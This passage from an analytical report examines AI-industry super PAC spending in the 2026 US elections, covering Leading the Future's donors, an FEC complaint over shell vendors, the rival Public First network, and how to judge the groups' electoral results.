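On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a primary for the state Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill earlier in the year, and he had campaigned against AI super PAC money. His win shows that a politician's career can survive defying the industry, although LTF had not spent $8 million against him.

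The two interpretations are compatible. The attack probably made Bores better known, but his defeat could still make another legislator wary of being attacked the same way. Much depends on whether that legislator expects help from Public First. Kovacevich thought Public First was signaling that politicians who lead on AI regulation can count on its support, but he also found it hard to imagine another race like this one. A legislator in a less prominent district might face Think Big without $17 million of friendly advertising.

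### The complaint about two Delaware companies

LTF's affiliates disclosed how much they spent on Bores and the other candidates, but not which firms did most of the work. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission were hiding these firms behind shell companies.

Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid 94.4% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave the addresses of mailbox services in Nevada. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company, and the only other client it found was American Mission Florida, which also used Summit Ridge. Yet the super PACs reported paying the two companies for work that usually requires several specialised firms. Think Big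 reported that Lantern's work included polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail and text messages.

A committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. In 1983 the FEC decided that Walter Mondale's presidential campaign did not have to name its media firm's subcontractors, because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Lantern and Summit Ridge, and that the super PACs therefore had to name the firms that ultimately received the money.

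The FEC has enforced this distinction before. In one case, Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate from Louisiana, paid for telephone calls through another vendor because the firm making them had links to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins admitted that he wanted to keep the firm's name out of his reports.

The evidence against LTF's affiliates is more circumstantial. The complaint does not identify who owns or runs either Delaware company, and it has no admission like Jenkins's. Still, the matching registration dates, the mailbox addresses and the lack of other clients make it hard to believe that these were two ordinary agencies. An investigation requires only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, and the evidence seems to meet that standard. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought committees must name subcontractors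 only when the first recipient merely passes the money on. The Campaign Legal Center is still challenging that dismissal in court.

The complaint is less reliable about the donors. It puts the network's funding at more than $125 million because it counts a16z's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and again under its founders' names. Koltai gave the same total in November. The filings show $75.1 million in contributions to LTF.

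In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Campaign Legal Center suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or trouble with politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. This is speculation. The vendors' names also matter because, under FEC rules, an advertisement can count as coordinated with a candidate if the super PAC and the campaign share a vendor that passes on information about the campaign's plans. Voters and rival campaigns cannot check for shared vendors if the reports list only Lantern and Summit Ridge.

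LTF's affiliates kept using the companies. By late October, the affiliates had sent more than $30 million through these companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings, and LTF had not responded to Sledge's request for comment.

The FEC could not act on the complaint either. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and by May it had gone more than a year without them and built up a backlog of hundreds of cases, NOTUS reported. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that it was down to two members in October. Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote on 1 December. The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. Confirming both would bring the FEC back to four members, who would all have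 to agree before it could investigate LTF's affiliates.

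## Venture capital's share of the money against state AI laws, May to October 2026

In May 2026, The New York Times calculated that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and its two founders had given $115.5 million to federal politics in the 2026 election cycle, more than any other known donor. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future (LTF).

### The largest known donor

| Recipient | What it supports | Amount | Share |
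|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national AI rules | $50.0 million | 43.3% |
| Fairshake | The cryptocurrency industry | $47.5 million | 41.1% |
| MAGA Inc. | President Trump | $12.0 million | 10.4% |
| Republican National Committee | The Republican Party | $0.9 million | 0.8% |
| All others | Mostly candidates and party groups | $5.1 million | 4.4% |
| **Total** | | **$115.5 million** | **100%** |

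The figures for Fairshake, MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee come from Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, which repeats the Times's count. The LTF figure comes from the group's filings, and the "all others" row is the remainder.

About 84% of the money went to two super PACs that each serve one industry and support candidates of both parties. That fits Horowitz's 2023 promise that the firm would be non-partisan. The rest went mostly to Republicans. Follow the Crypto, which tracks the cryptocurrency industry's political money, lists $1.75 million from the firm and its staff to a super PAC for Senate Republicans, about $480,000 to the party's Senate campaign committee, and $188,600 to the Democratic committee.

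The tracker also lists dozens of small direct contributions to members of both parties, often made within a day or two of each other by Andreessen, Horowitz and Chris Dixon, another a16z partner. In late March 2026, Horowitz and Dixon each gave $5,000 to Jimmy Gomez, one of the five House Democrats whom advocacy groups asked three weeks later to reject LTF's support.

The Times put the firm's giving in the 2024 cycle at about $63 million, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. The new total is 83% higher, but much of that increase depends on which date separates the two cycles. On 6 November 2024, the day after the presidential election, a16z gave more than $23 million to crypto super PACs, and the Times seems to have counted this money towards 2026.

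Later figures support that reading. Duong, a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, counted only contributions since January 2025 and found that a16z and its founders had given $74 million to the main crypto and AI groups. Subtracting LTF's $50 million leaves $24 million for crypto. That is $23.5 million less than the Times's figure for Fairshake, a gap nearly equal to the November gift.

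If the November gift belongs to the 2024 cycle, the firm gave roughly $86 million in that cycle and $92 million in the next one up to May 2026, a rise of only about 7% with six months of campaigning left. The firm's choice of causes changed more. *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, suggests that a16z has "apparently shifted priorities" from crypto to AI. This looks right if donations are counted from January 2025, because AI then received twice as much as crypto, but it looks wrong on the Times's dates, which give the two causes almost equal amounts.

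The starting date also affects the ranking. Latin Times gives the Times's figures for the next three donors: $102.9 million from the investor George Soros, $85 million from Elon Musk and $81.8 million from Jeff Yass, who co-founded a trading firm. If a16z's total included only the $92 million since January 2025, the firm would rank behind Soros, unless part of his total also dates from late 2024.

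By late July the ranking of the largest donors had not changed. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) put Soros and his son at about $102.8 million and Musk at $90 million or more by the end of June. Its figure for Yass, over $55 million, is lower than the Times's, probably because it comes from a count that stopped on 1 March. None of these totals covers the autumn, so Musk or Soros may have overtaken the firm before the election.

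The ranking also counts a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz as one donor. Splitting the $115.5 million evenly between the two men would put each at about $58 million, less than Soros, Musk or Yass gave. A16z's first place therefore reflects the money its leaders direct together and does not make either man the country's largest donor.

### One firm or an industry

Three venture investors or pairs of investors appear in the filings of LTF and its federal affiliates.

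| Donor | Firm | Recipient | Amount | Share of venture money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | a16z | Leading the Future | $50,000,000 | 98.5% |
| Ron Conway | SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 | 1.0% |
| Joe Lonsdale, through Lonsdale Enterprises | 8VC | American Mission | $250,000 | 0.5% |

Venture money made up about 67% of the $75.85 million that LTF's federal super PACs had received from outside donors. Excluding a16z's gifts, other venture money made up about 3% of the remaining $25.85 million.

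Conway, a Democratic donor who supported Kamala Harris in 2024 according to the Brennan Center, gave to LTF's Democratic arm, and Lonsdale gave to its Republican arm, so each could back AI-friendly candidates without paying for the other party's. Andreessen and Horowitz gave to the parent committee and let its staff divide the money.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. But the Innovation Council, the pro-Trump effort associated with him, stayed out of the primaries where LTF was spending, so it adds little to the industry's known total.

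The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which had lobbied for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, does not appear among LTF's donors. Its conventional political committee, VenturePAC, can accept at most $5,000 a year from one person. Follow the Crypto lists one $5,000 gift to VenturePAC from an a16z investor, Vineeta Agarwala, in April 2025. The association's letters are evidence that much of the industry shares a16z's position on state laws, but its members spent almost nothing on them.

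Other venture firms had good reason to leave the expense to a16z. If Congress overrides state AI laws, every investor in AI companies, including Sequoia, benefits whether or not it paid for LTF's advertisements. The lack of other large gifts is therefore weak evidence that other firms disagree with a16z. They may only have been unwilling to spend money, or to annoy Democrats, for something they could get free.

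Other venture firms have also lobbied less than a16z. *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* notes that Founders Fund reports little or no federal lobbying. But one of its partners, Trae Stephens, helped lead the Defense Department's transition after the 2016 election, and the firm's network has unusually good access to the Pentagon and the White House. A venture firm can have political influence without spending much, so a16z's share of the money is probably larger than its share of the industry's influence.

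Even some totals for the whole technology industry are mostly a16z's money. Public Citizen found that "Big Tech" and AI corporations had put $60 million into federal super PACs and similar committees by the end of March 2026. Of that, $51.65 million, or 86%, came from a16z. The "Big Tech" label fits a16z poorly, since the firm claims to represent "Little Tech" against the largest companies.

Those federal figures leave out Meta, which was spending $65 million on state-level super PACs to oppose state legislators who favour AI regulation. Adding that to the $75.85 million in Leading the Future's federal network gives about $141 million, of which a16z's founders supplied 35% and Meta 46%. On this count, Meta was a larger source of money against state AI laws than venture capital, and nearly all the venture money came from one firm.

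### Brockman and Conway draw back

The founders of a16z supplied two-thirds of the network's federal money, though they gave no more than they had promised. Their share would have been about half if OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had paid the second half of their pledge.

In a May 2026 interview, Stan reports, Greg Brockman said he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions. On 1 June OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had made no donations to super PACs or candidates, did not direct LTF and had no view into its operations. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of the post that day.

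OpenAI's post may be accurate about the company, but Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had both been involved with LTF from the start. Employees who objected to LTF had reason to think a statement about formal separation did not settle the matter.

About ten days after the post, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. He had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship", according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. He did not announce the decision publicly, and it became widely known only when the Times reported it on 30 September. CNBC's July estimate that the two AI camps had raised more than $200 million was based on the groups' own totals, so it probably still included the missing $25 million.

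In July, seven OpenAI employees, some of whom worked on AI risks, gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter LTF (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Guardrails Alliance later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. The group had an interest in that explanation, but Brockman's apologetic message to staff supports it.

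The payment was already two months late when OpenAI published its post, and the employees' donations became public a month after Brockman told staff he would stop. So either the protests had begun to affect him well before June, or something else also held the money back. If the protests were the main cause, they cost LTF more than a hundred times what the seven employees gave to its opponent.

No comparable revolt at a16z has become public. OpenAI depends on researchers who could easily work for a rival, and some of them joined because of its stated concern for safety. A16z announced in 2023 that it would take part in elections, so anyone who has joined since knew its politics.

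Conway's change of mind became public in October, when Jay Carney, who works for him, told Politico that Conway regretted giving money to LTF (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Carney was President Barack Obama's press secretary and later a senior executive at Amazon. He is now a general partner at SV Angel and its head of policy and communications (Clarke, 2026, *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*).

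Carney's job gave him a reason to publicise Conway's regret. A month earlier, Legum and Crosby (2026) had described him in *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* as the AI industry's choice to rebuild its ties with Democrats. More than a hundred Democratic campaign workers had also just asked their party's leaders to refuse LTF's money. Distancing Conway from LTF would help with both problems. Still, Conway's regret is easy to believe, because he had broken with Fairshake in 2024 after it spent heavily against a Democratic senator.

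Hashim and Irwin argue that LTF repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves. This explains Conway better than Brockman, because the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. and help for Republicans is unlikely to have put them off. Brockman's difficulty was with his own employees, who objected to LTF's position on regulation.

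LTF reported no new donations between July and September, so its total remained at $75.1 million, unchanged since the a16z gift on 11 February. This gap of more than seven months suggests that LTF had become unattractive to new donors, since it could have accepted more money despite its reserves, as it did in February when it already held $39 million. The gap doesn't prove this, because the network still had over $20 million and little need to raise money that it was not spending.

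The filings show no further contributions from Andreessen or Horowitz. Transformer's tracker lists four contributions to Leading the Future under a16z's name, totalling $50 million. Two days after the election, Stan (2026) still put the founders' gifts at $25 million each in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A donation made after 14 October would first have appeared in the reports due on 3 December.

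Neither founder seems to have explained the February payment publicly. The firm's essays on what state laws cost startups come closest, but they explain only why a16z wanted a national law, not why it spent $50 million on elections to get one. Andreessen and Horowitz most likely made the payment because they had promised it. Their decision not to add to it is more informative. They saw that the Brockmans' money had not arrived and did not make up the shortfall, perhaps because LTF had enough cash or because the first $50 million had achieved less than they hoped.

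### The money on the other side

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the rival network, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at LTF's spending against candidates who favour regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That explanation is plausible because the ten days began just before Alex Bores lost his primary in Manhattan, but the group also has a fundraising motive for offering it.

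| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for election advertising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz, through a16z | Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Donors it has not named | Public First Action | About $60 million | Within limits |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
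| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | $215,000 | Yes |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both could be used only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election. Many people had assumed that the first gift could be spent on elections. After the restriction became known, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* questioned whether supporters of AI safeguards had as much influence in the elections as people had believed.

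Despite the restriction, Anthropic's donation can allow Public First Action to spend more on elections. Under the rules for this type of nonprofit, Public First Action may not make electing candidates its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its budget on elections. If it spends $60 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, it can put just under $30 million into elections. If it also spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, its budget rises to $100 million and its limit for elections to just under $50 million, so it can spend up to $20 million more of its other donors' money on elections.

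In general, the limit is just under (U + R)/2, where U is the unrestricted money the group spends and R is the restricted money, and it cannot exceed U. Each restricted dollar can therefore free about 50 cents for elections. This probably made little difference in the primaries. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on them. LTF's share was about $27.4 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First, below even the lower limit. But Transformer warned that the group might have to keep its political spending well under half, and Anthropic's money would matter more under a stricter limit.

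Some money from Anthropic's staff can go directly into elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to Public First's super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In April, the company also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and gives the money to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) says many large companies use this kind of committee.

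Newer groups supporting AI safeguards joined in the autumn. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October and had spent $1.2 million against candidates LTF supported. Another super PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047.

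Hashim and Irwin concluded from these figures that the AI safety groups, rather than LTF, had emerged as a major funding force. They are right about the direction of funding, since LTF was receiving nothing while its opponents were still raising money, but the two sides' totals were closer. Including Anthropic's second gift, the rival network had raised at least $100 million, more than LTF's federal super PACs had. Most of that money was in a nonprofit that could spend less than half of it on elections, whereas LTF had no such limit.

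### The argument over concentrated money

The Campaign Legal Center argues that an "incredibly small group" of AI companies, executives and investors is buying influence over the rules for its own industry. It counts more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 elections, meant to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies. The Center says money on this scale drowns out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

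The Center is right that very few donors are involved, but its $180 million total combines donors with very different policy aims. The total appears to cover more than LTF, since a16z and the Brockmans together gave LTF only $75 million. The Center may have added Anthropic's $40 million and Meta's $65 million to reach $180 million. If so, more than a fifth of the money came from Anthropic, which wanted stricter rules and had barred the use of its money in elections.

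Public Citizen counted $517 million in corporate spending on the 2026 elections by the end of March, more than in the whole 2024 cycle. Crypto, AI, technology and online betting companies supplied 57% of it, and a16z is the largest corporate donor in the group's table of these industries. Public Citizen calls super PACs such as Fairshake and LTF "corporate supremacist" because they put one industry's interests ahead of any party or candidate, and reward or punish politicians on that basis.

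This describes LTF's method fairly well. Public Citizen also argues that such money drowns out voters, but one of its own researchers, Rick Claypool, later gave a reason to doubt that. He told Sledge in October that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If LTF spent tens of millions while public opinion turned against its cause, its money did not drown out the public. Campaign professionals whom Lake interviewed also warned against reading too much into the success of the biggest spenders, since donors prefer candidates who are already likely to win.

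The critics have a stronger case about influence over politicians than about influence over voters. Few people can make a member of Congress fear an $8 million advertising campaign, and a16z's founders paid for most of the one LTF ran against Bores. They also had access to the White House that ordinary citizens lack. Andreessen joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026, according to Engadget. The Revolving Door Project cites an anonymous former White House official's claim that a16z's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, had veto power over AI proposals, though the official may have exaggerated.

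It is hard to tell how much of this access came from donations. Engadget concedes that donations alone cannot explain the administration's friendliness to a16z's investments. If money did help, the $12 million for MAGA Inc. is a more likely cause than the $50 million for LTF, because Trump's staff had objected to LTF from the start. The LTF money gave the donors a way to pressure Congress.

Supporters of LTF can answer that its donors are public. This is a strong reply for the February gift, because anyone can look up the date, the amount, the company that paid and the two men who bore the cost. Public First Action, by contrast, has not named the donors of about $60 million, which is more than a16z gave to LTF. The reply is weaker for the rest of LTF's network, which has announced about $39 million from sources that do not appear in federal filings and has paid most of its advertising money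 to two companies whose owners are unknown. Disclosure also does not resolve the critics' main complaint, which is that two people can give $50 million at all.

A second defence is that the other side spends too. In Manhattan, groups supporting Bores spent about twice as much as LTF spent against him. This competition protects candidates from being overwhelmed, at least in races that both networks care about. It does little to answer the Campaign Legal Center's objection, since most of the money on both sides came from people with large stakes in AI companies. It may even make the problem worse. Public First's organisers credited LTF's attacks for their own fundraising, and if each side raises more in response to the other, candidates will need wealthy backers to survive.

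LTF's accounts offer little direct support for the defence a16z would make, that startups need someone to speak for them. Perplexity, the only AI company besides a16z's own on the parent committee's list of donors, gave $100,000, or one five-hundredth of what a16z's founders gave. That is not surprising if startups are short of money, and an investor can reasonably pay for advocacy on their behalf. But the investor then also chooses the message, and startups that would accept New York's or California's rules, or that sell tools for complying with them, had no vote on how LTF spent its money.

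The concern about startups is a better reason to listen to them than to fund a super PAC. The American Innovators Network and the NVCA already made the startups' case to legislators, who have responded by exempting small developers from many requirements. LTF added the power to spend against legislators who listened and still disagreed, and that power belonged mainly to a16z's founders and the Brockmans.

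The remedies critics propose would affect the two networks differently. The DISCLOSE Act, which Public Citizen supports, would require nonprofits that spend on elections to name their large donors. It would reveal more about who funds Public First Action and LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, but almost nothing new about the February gift. A cap on donations to super PACs, like the one in force before 2010, would have blocked nearly all of that gift.

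Restoring that cap would require a new ruling or a constitutional amendment, and both groups of critics want the current legal framework overturned. If the cap applied only to super PACs, wealthy donors could avoid it by giving to nonprofits, which can spend only a limited share of their money on elections but usually don't have to name their donors. Congress would need to pass both reforms together, or a future gift like a16z's might not appear in the public record.

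## The general election and its effect on AI legislation, October to December 2026

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Leading the Future (LTF) had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. That was little more than a third of what its network had spent on the primaries.

Citation Needed's tracker lists $37.6 million of federal spending for the whole cycle. Subtracting what the network spent on the primaries gives nearly the same figure and shows how it divided its autumn money between the parties.

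| | Primaries | General election | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $9.1 million | $1.5 million | $10.6 million |
| For Republicans | $10.2 million | $8.6 million | $18.8 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 | $8.2 million |
| **Total** | **$27.4 million** | **$10.2 million** | **$37.6 million** |

The columns are off by up to $0.1 million because of rounding. LTF had supported the two parties almost equally in the primaries, but about 85% of its general-election money went to Republicans. One Senate race accounts for a large part of the difference, but even without it, Republicans received at least twice as much as Democrats.

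The Intercept's Matt Sledge suggested a reason for spending on candidates who hardly needed help in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). "The goal may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress," he said, because a few members who can stop a regulation may be as useful as members who can pass a law. But blocking federal rules would not be enough for LTF. It also needs Congress to pass legislation, since state AI laws stay in force if Congress does nothing.

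At least one of the candidates Leading the Future supported was an odd choice. Hashim and Irwin point out that the group spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The 5% finding

Five days before the election, Sledge reported that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He took the spending data from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records and used independent race ratings to decide which races were contested.

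The 5% figure is easy to misread because the total includes primary spending, and it mostly reflects how much the two main networks, LTF's and Public First's, had already spent by the summer. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, or $59.2 million altogether. Five percent of that is about $3 million, which is about 35% of general-election spending alone.

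Sledge's count also ended about a week before the election. LTF had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, so it spent nearly $3 million more before the vote. Even if all the additional money had gone to contested races and Public First had spent nothing more, the share would have risen only to about 9%.

Molly White's figures seem to contradict Sledge's, but both can be right because AI groups did most of their competitive spending in primaries. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had put nearly three-quarters of their money, $179.9 million, into 44 competitive races. White counts a general-election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rates it Toss-up or Lean, and a primary if the polls were close. Three contests accounted for $105.6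 million of the total. Crypto groups dominated two of them, the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska, and the third was the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost.

Sledge and the observers he interviewed thought the networks had held back because the public had turned against AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. LTF may also have been saving money for the 2028 election, since it had no new donors.

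### The South Carolina Senate race

LTF's largest general-election expenditure supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina and the sister of the late Senator Lindsey Graham. Two LTF affiliates, American Mission and the newly formed Building the Future, spent more than $4.8 million supporting her, according to *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026). White first counted nearly $4.1 million, and Citation Needed's tracker later showed $5.2 million, probably because records of late purchases were still coming in. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

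The seat looked safe when LTF began spending on it. Wu (2026) wrote in *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* that most observers still considered it reliably Republican in mid-September, although some recent polls had encouraged Democrats. Later that month, a website attacking Graham listed just over $1.1 million in AI money behind her. If that figure was accurate, about $4 million of the final $5.2 million came afterwards, when the seat was in more danger. South Carolina accounted for roughly 40% of LTF's general-election spending. The network's largest expenditure was therefore on a competitive race, but most of its money still went to safe seats.

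The website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), used the donations against Graham. It quoted her as saying "We have to have data centers", accused her of backing tax breaks for them, and named Greg Brockman and a16z's founders as donors to the super PAC supporting her. LTF's affiliates had usually avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, but they could not stop an opponent from bringing it up. The disclosure rules for super PACs had made the donors' names public.

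This doesn't show that LTF's help caused Graham's defeat. She had publicly defended data centres, so Andrews could have attacked her for it even without LTF's involvement. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, also failed to get her elected, though it spent $13 million in the race, well over twice as much as LTF's affiliates.

### Building the Future

Late in the campaign, the LTF network created Building the Future, a super PAC to support candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. Even if all of that supported Graham, at least $2.7 million of the spending on her behalf must have come from American Mission.

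LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, was already working on the same issue. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that in September the nonprofit said it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, starting in three battleground states. That is a hundred times what LTF had reported giving it by the end of June. If the nonprofit had $50 million, nearly all of it came from sources that do not appear in LTF's reports up to that date.

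As of early December, no public record identified Building the Future's donors, and Citation Needed's tracker showed that it had raised nothing. Hashim and Irwin had pointed out in October that it must have received money after 30 September, because it had already spent $400,000 on Graham.

The most likely source of Building the Future's $2.5 million is LTF itself. American Mission spent $16.3 million during the cycle but raised only $250,000 from outside donors, and LTF, its parent committee, supplied the rest. According to the tracker, the whole network relies on the same main backers, chiefly a16z and the Brockmans. If LTF funded Building the Future from its pooled account, about two-thirds of the money, or $1.7 million, came from a16z's founders. The other plausible source is Build American AI, a type of nonprofit that may give money to a super PAC. The super PAC would then have to report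 only the nonprofit's name.

The post-election reports, which were due on 3 December and cover 15 October to 23 November, should show whether Andreessen or Horowitz gave more in the last weeks of the campaign. In early December, Citation Needed's tracker still listed $75.1 million in contributions to LTF, with nothing from either man since 11 February, but it may not yet have included the new reports.

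### Three ways to score a super PAC

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that LTF was modelled on, shows how much a super PAC's record depends on how people count it. After the election, its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the competitive races from the rest.

| Measure | Fairshake's record in 2026 | Score |
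|---|---|---|
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races with a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general-election races | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Money behind winners | About half of $154.5 million | About 50% |

White's two groups of races add up to 84 wins in 92, which differs slightly from the spokesman's count but gives almost the same percentage.

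A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing more candidates who are sure to win. If Fairshake had supported another 74 safe candidates, its record would have improved to 158 of 166, or 95%. At $150,000 each, this would have cost about $11 million. Crypto groups did spend almost exactly $150,000 in each of 26 seats, and White thinks such payments reward loyal politicians and pad the win rate.

LTF's leaders also presented their record as a series of wins. In the spring, Zac Moffatt cited the group's primary successes to Fox News without distinguishing close races from easy ones.

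The win rate in competitive races leaves out the easy wins that pad a record, but it gives a $200,000 purchase the same weight as a $50 million campaign. It also rests on few races. Fairshake's combined rate was 56%, but White's figures imply that it won nine of 14 competitive primaries and then only one of four competitive races in November.

Measuring a group's success by the share of its money spent on winners gives large campaigns their proper weight, but a single race can then determine the result. Fairshake's largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat two years after the group claimed credit for removing him. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes Politico's figure of $55 million for the campaign to stop him. If all of that was Fairshake's money, leaving out Ohio would raise that share from about half to nearly four-fifths.

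LTF does better than Fairshake on this measure, partly because it avoided most close races in November. It spent $5.2 million on Graham, $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $0.5 million on Laurie Buckhout, who won her primary in North Carolina but lost the general election. Those three losing candidates account for 19% of its federal spending, so at most 81% went to the winning side. That share includes the $8.2 million it spent against Bores, but Micah Lasher, who beat him, wants much the same regulation. If that money isn't counted as a success, the share falls to at most 59%, and much of the remainder supported candidates who were likely to win anyway.

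White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner, and $74.7 million spent on the losing side, about $64 million of it in Ohio. These totals are weak evidence of how LTF performed, because White's list clearly connects LTF with only two of the twelve races, Graham's and Buckhout's. Much of the other AI money came from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future or from Public First, which wants stricter rules than LTF does. White also counts a Colorado race as a win for AI money because Public First opposed the losing Republican, though LTF had no obvious reason to welcome that result.

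### Whether the money changed the results

None of these scores shows what would have happened without the money. Super PACs choose their races, and those choices can distort the record. The money looks effective when it goes to safe candidates, but useless or even harmful when it goes to candidates who were already losing ground. Most of LTF's spending on Graham seems to have been an attempt to rescue a struggling candidate.

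The national swing to the Democrats also affected every Republican whom LTF supported. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. The two networks wanted different policies, so if voters had mainly been punishing LTF's position on AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which overstates AI's role in a Democratic wave.

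Much larger donors could not overcome the swing either. Elon Musk gave more than $470 million to political groups during the cycle, according to Gil. A significant part of it supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost.

Research on campaigns gives some reason to expect small effects in general elections. In a 2018 study, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate of its effect on how people vote in a general election was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot use party labels to choose a side.

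Television advertising may work better. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that saw different amounts of it between 2000 and 2018. They found that it changed votes, with larger effects in elections for lower offices than in presidential ones. But the effects can fade quickly. In 2006, four researchers persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when it ran about $2 million of early advertising. Perry gained support where the advertisements ran, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later.

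These studies mostly measure campaign contact or advertising in general, so they do not show how effective super PACs are. A super PAC's dollar may buy less advertising than a candidate's, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates before an election but can charge outside groups more. Still, the research suggests that LTF was right to concentrate on primaries if it wanted to change results. The $8.2 million it spent against Bores was more likely to move votes than the same amount would have been in a contest between a Democrat and a Republican.

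### What was left

Stan, again citing WIRED, reports that LTF finished the election with just over $20 million. Other figures suggest it may have had more. Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis puts the network's reported cash at $34 million shortly before the vote, and LTF's own accounts suggest a similar amount. LTF had received about $76 million from outside donors and bank interest. Subtracting $37.6 million of federal advertising and $3.5 million of known transfers to the Florida committee and the nonprofit leaves about $35 million before running costs.

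Running costs are unlikely to explain the gap, since the parent committee spent only about $350,000 on them in the first quarter. LTF may have sent more money to state races or to Build American AI after June, or the $20 million may not include every committee in the network. Citation Needed's tracker shows no cash, but no other account supports this.

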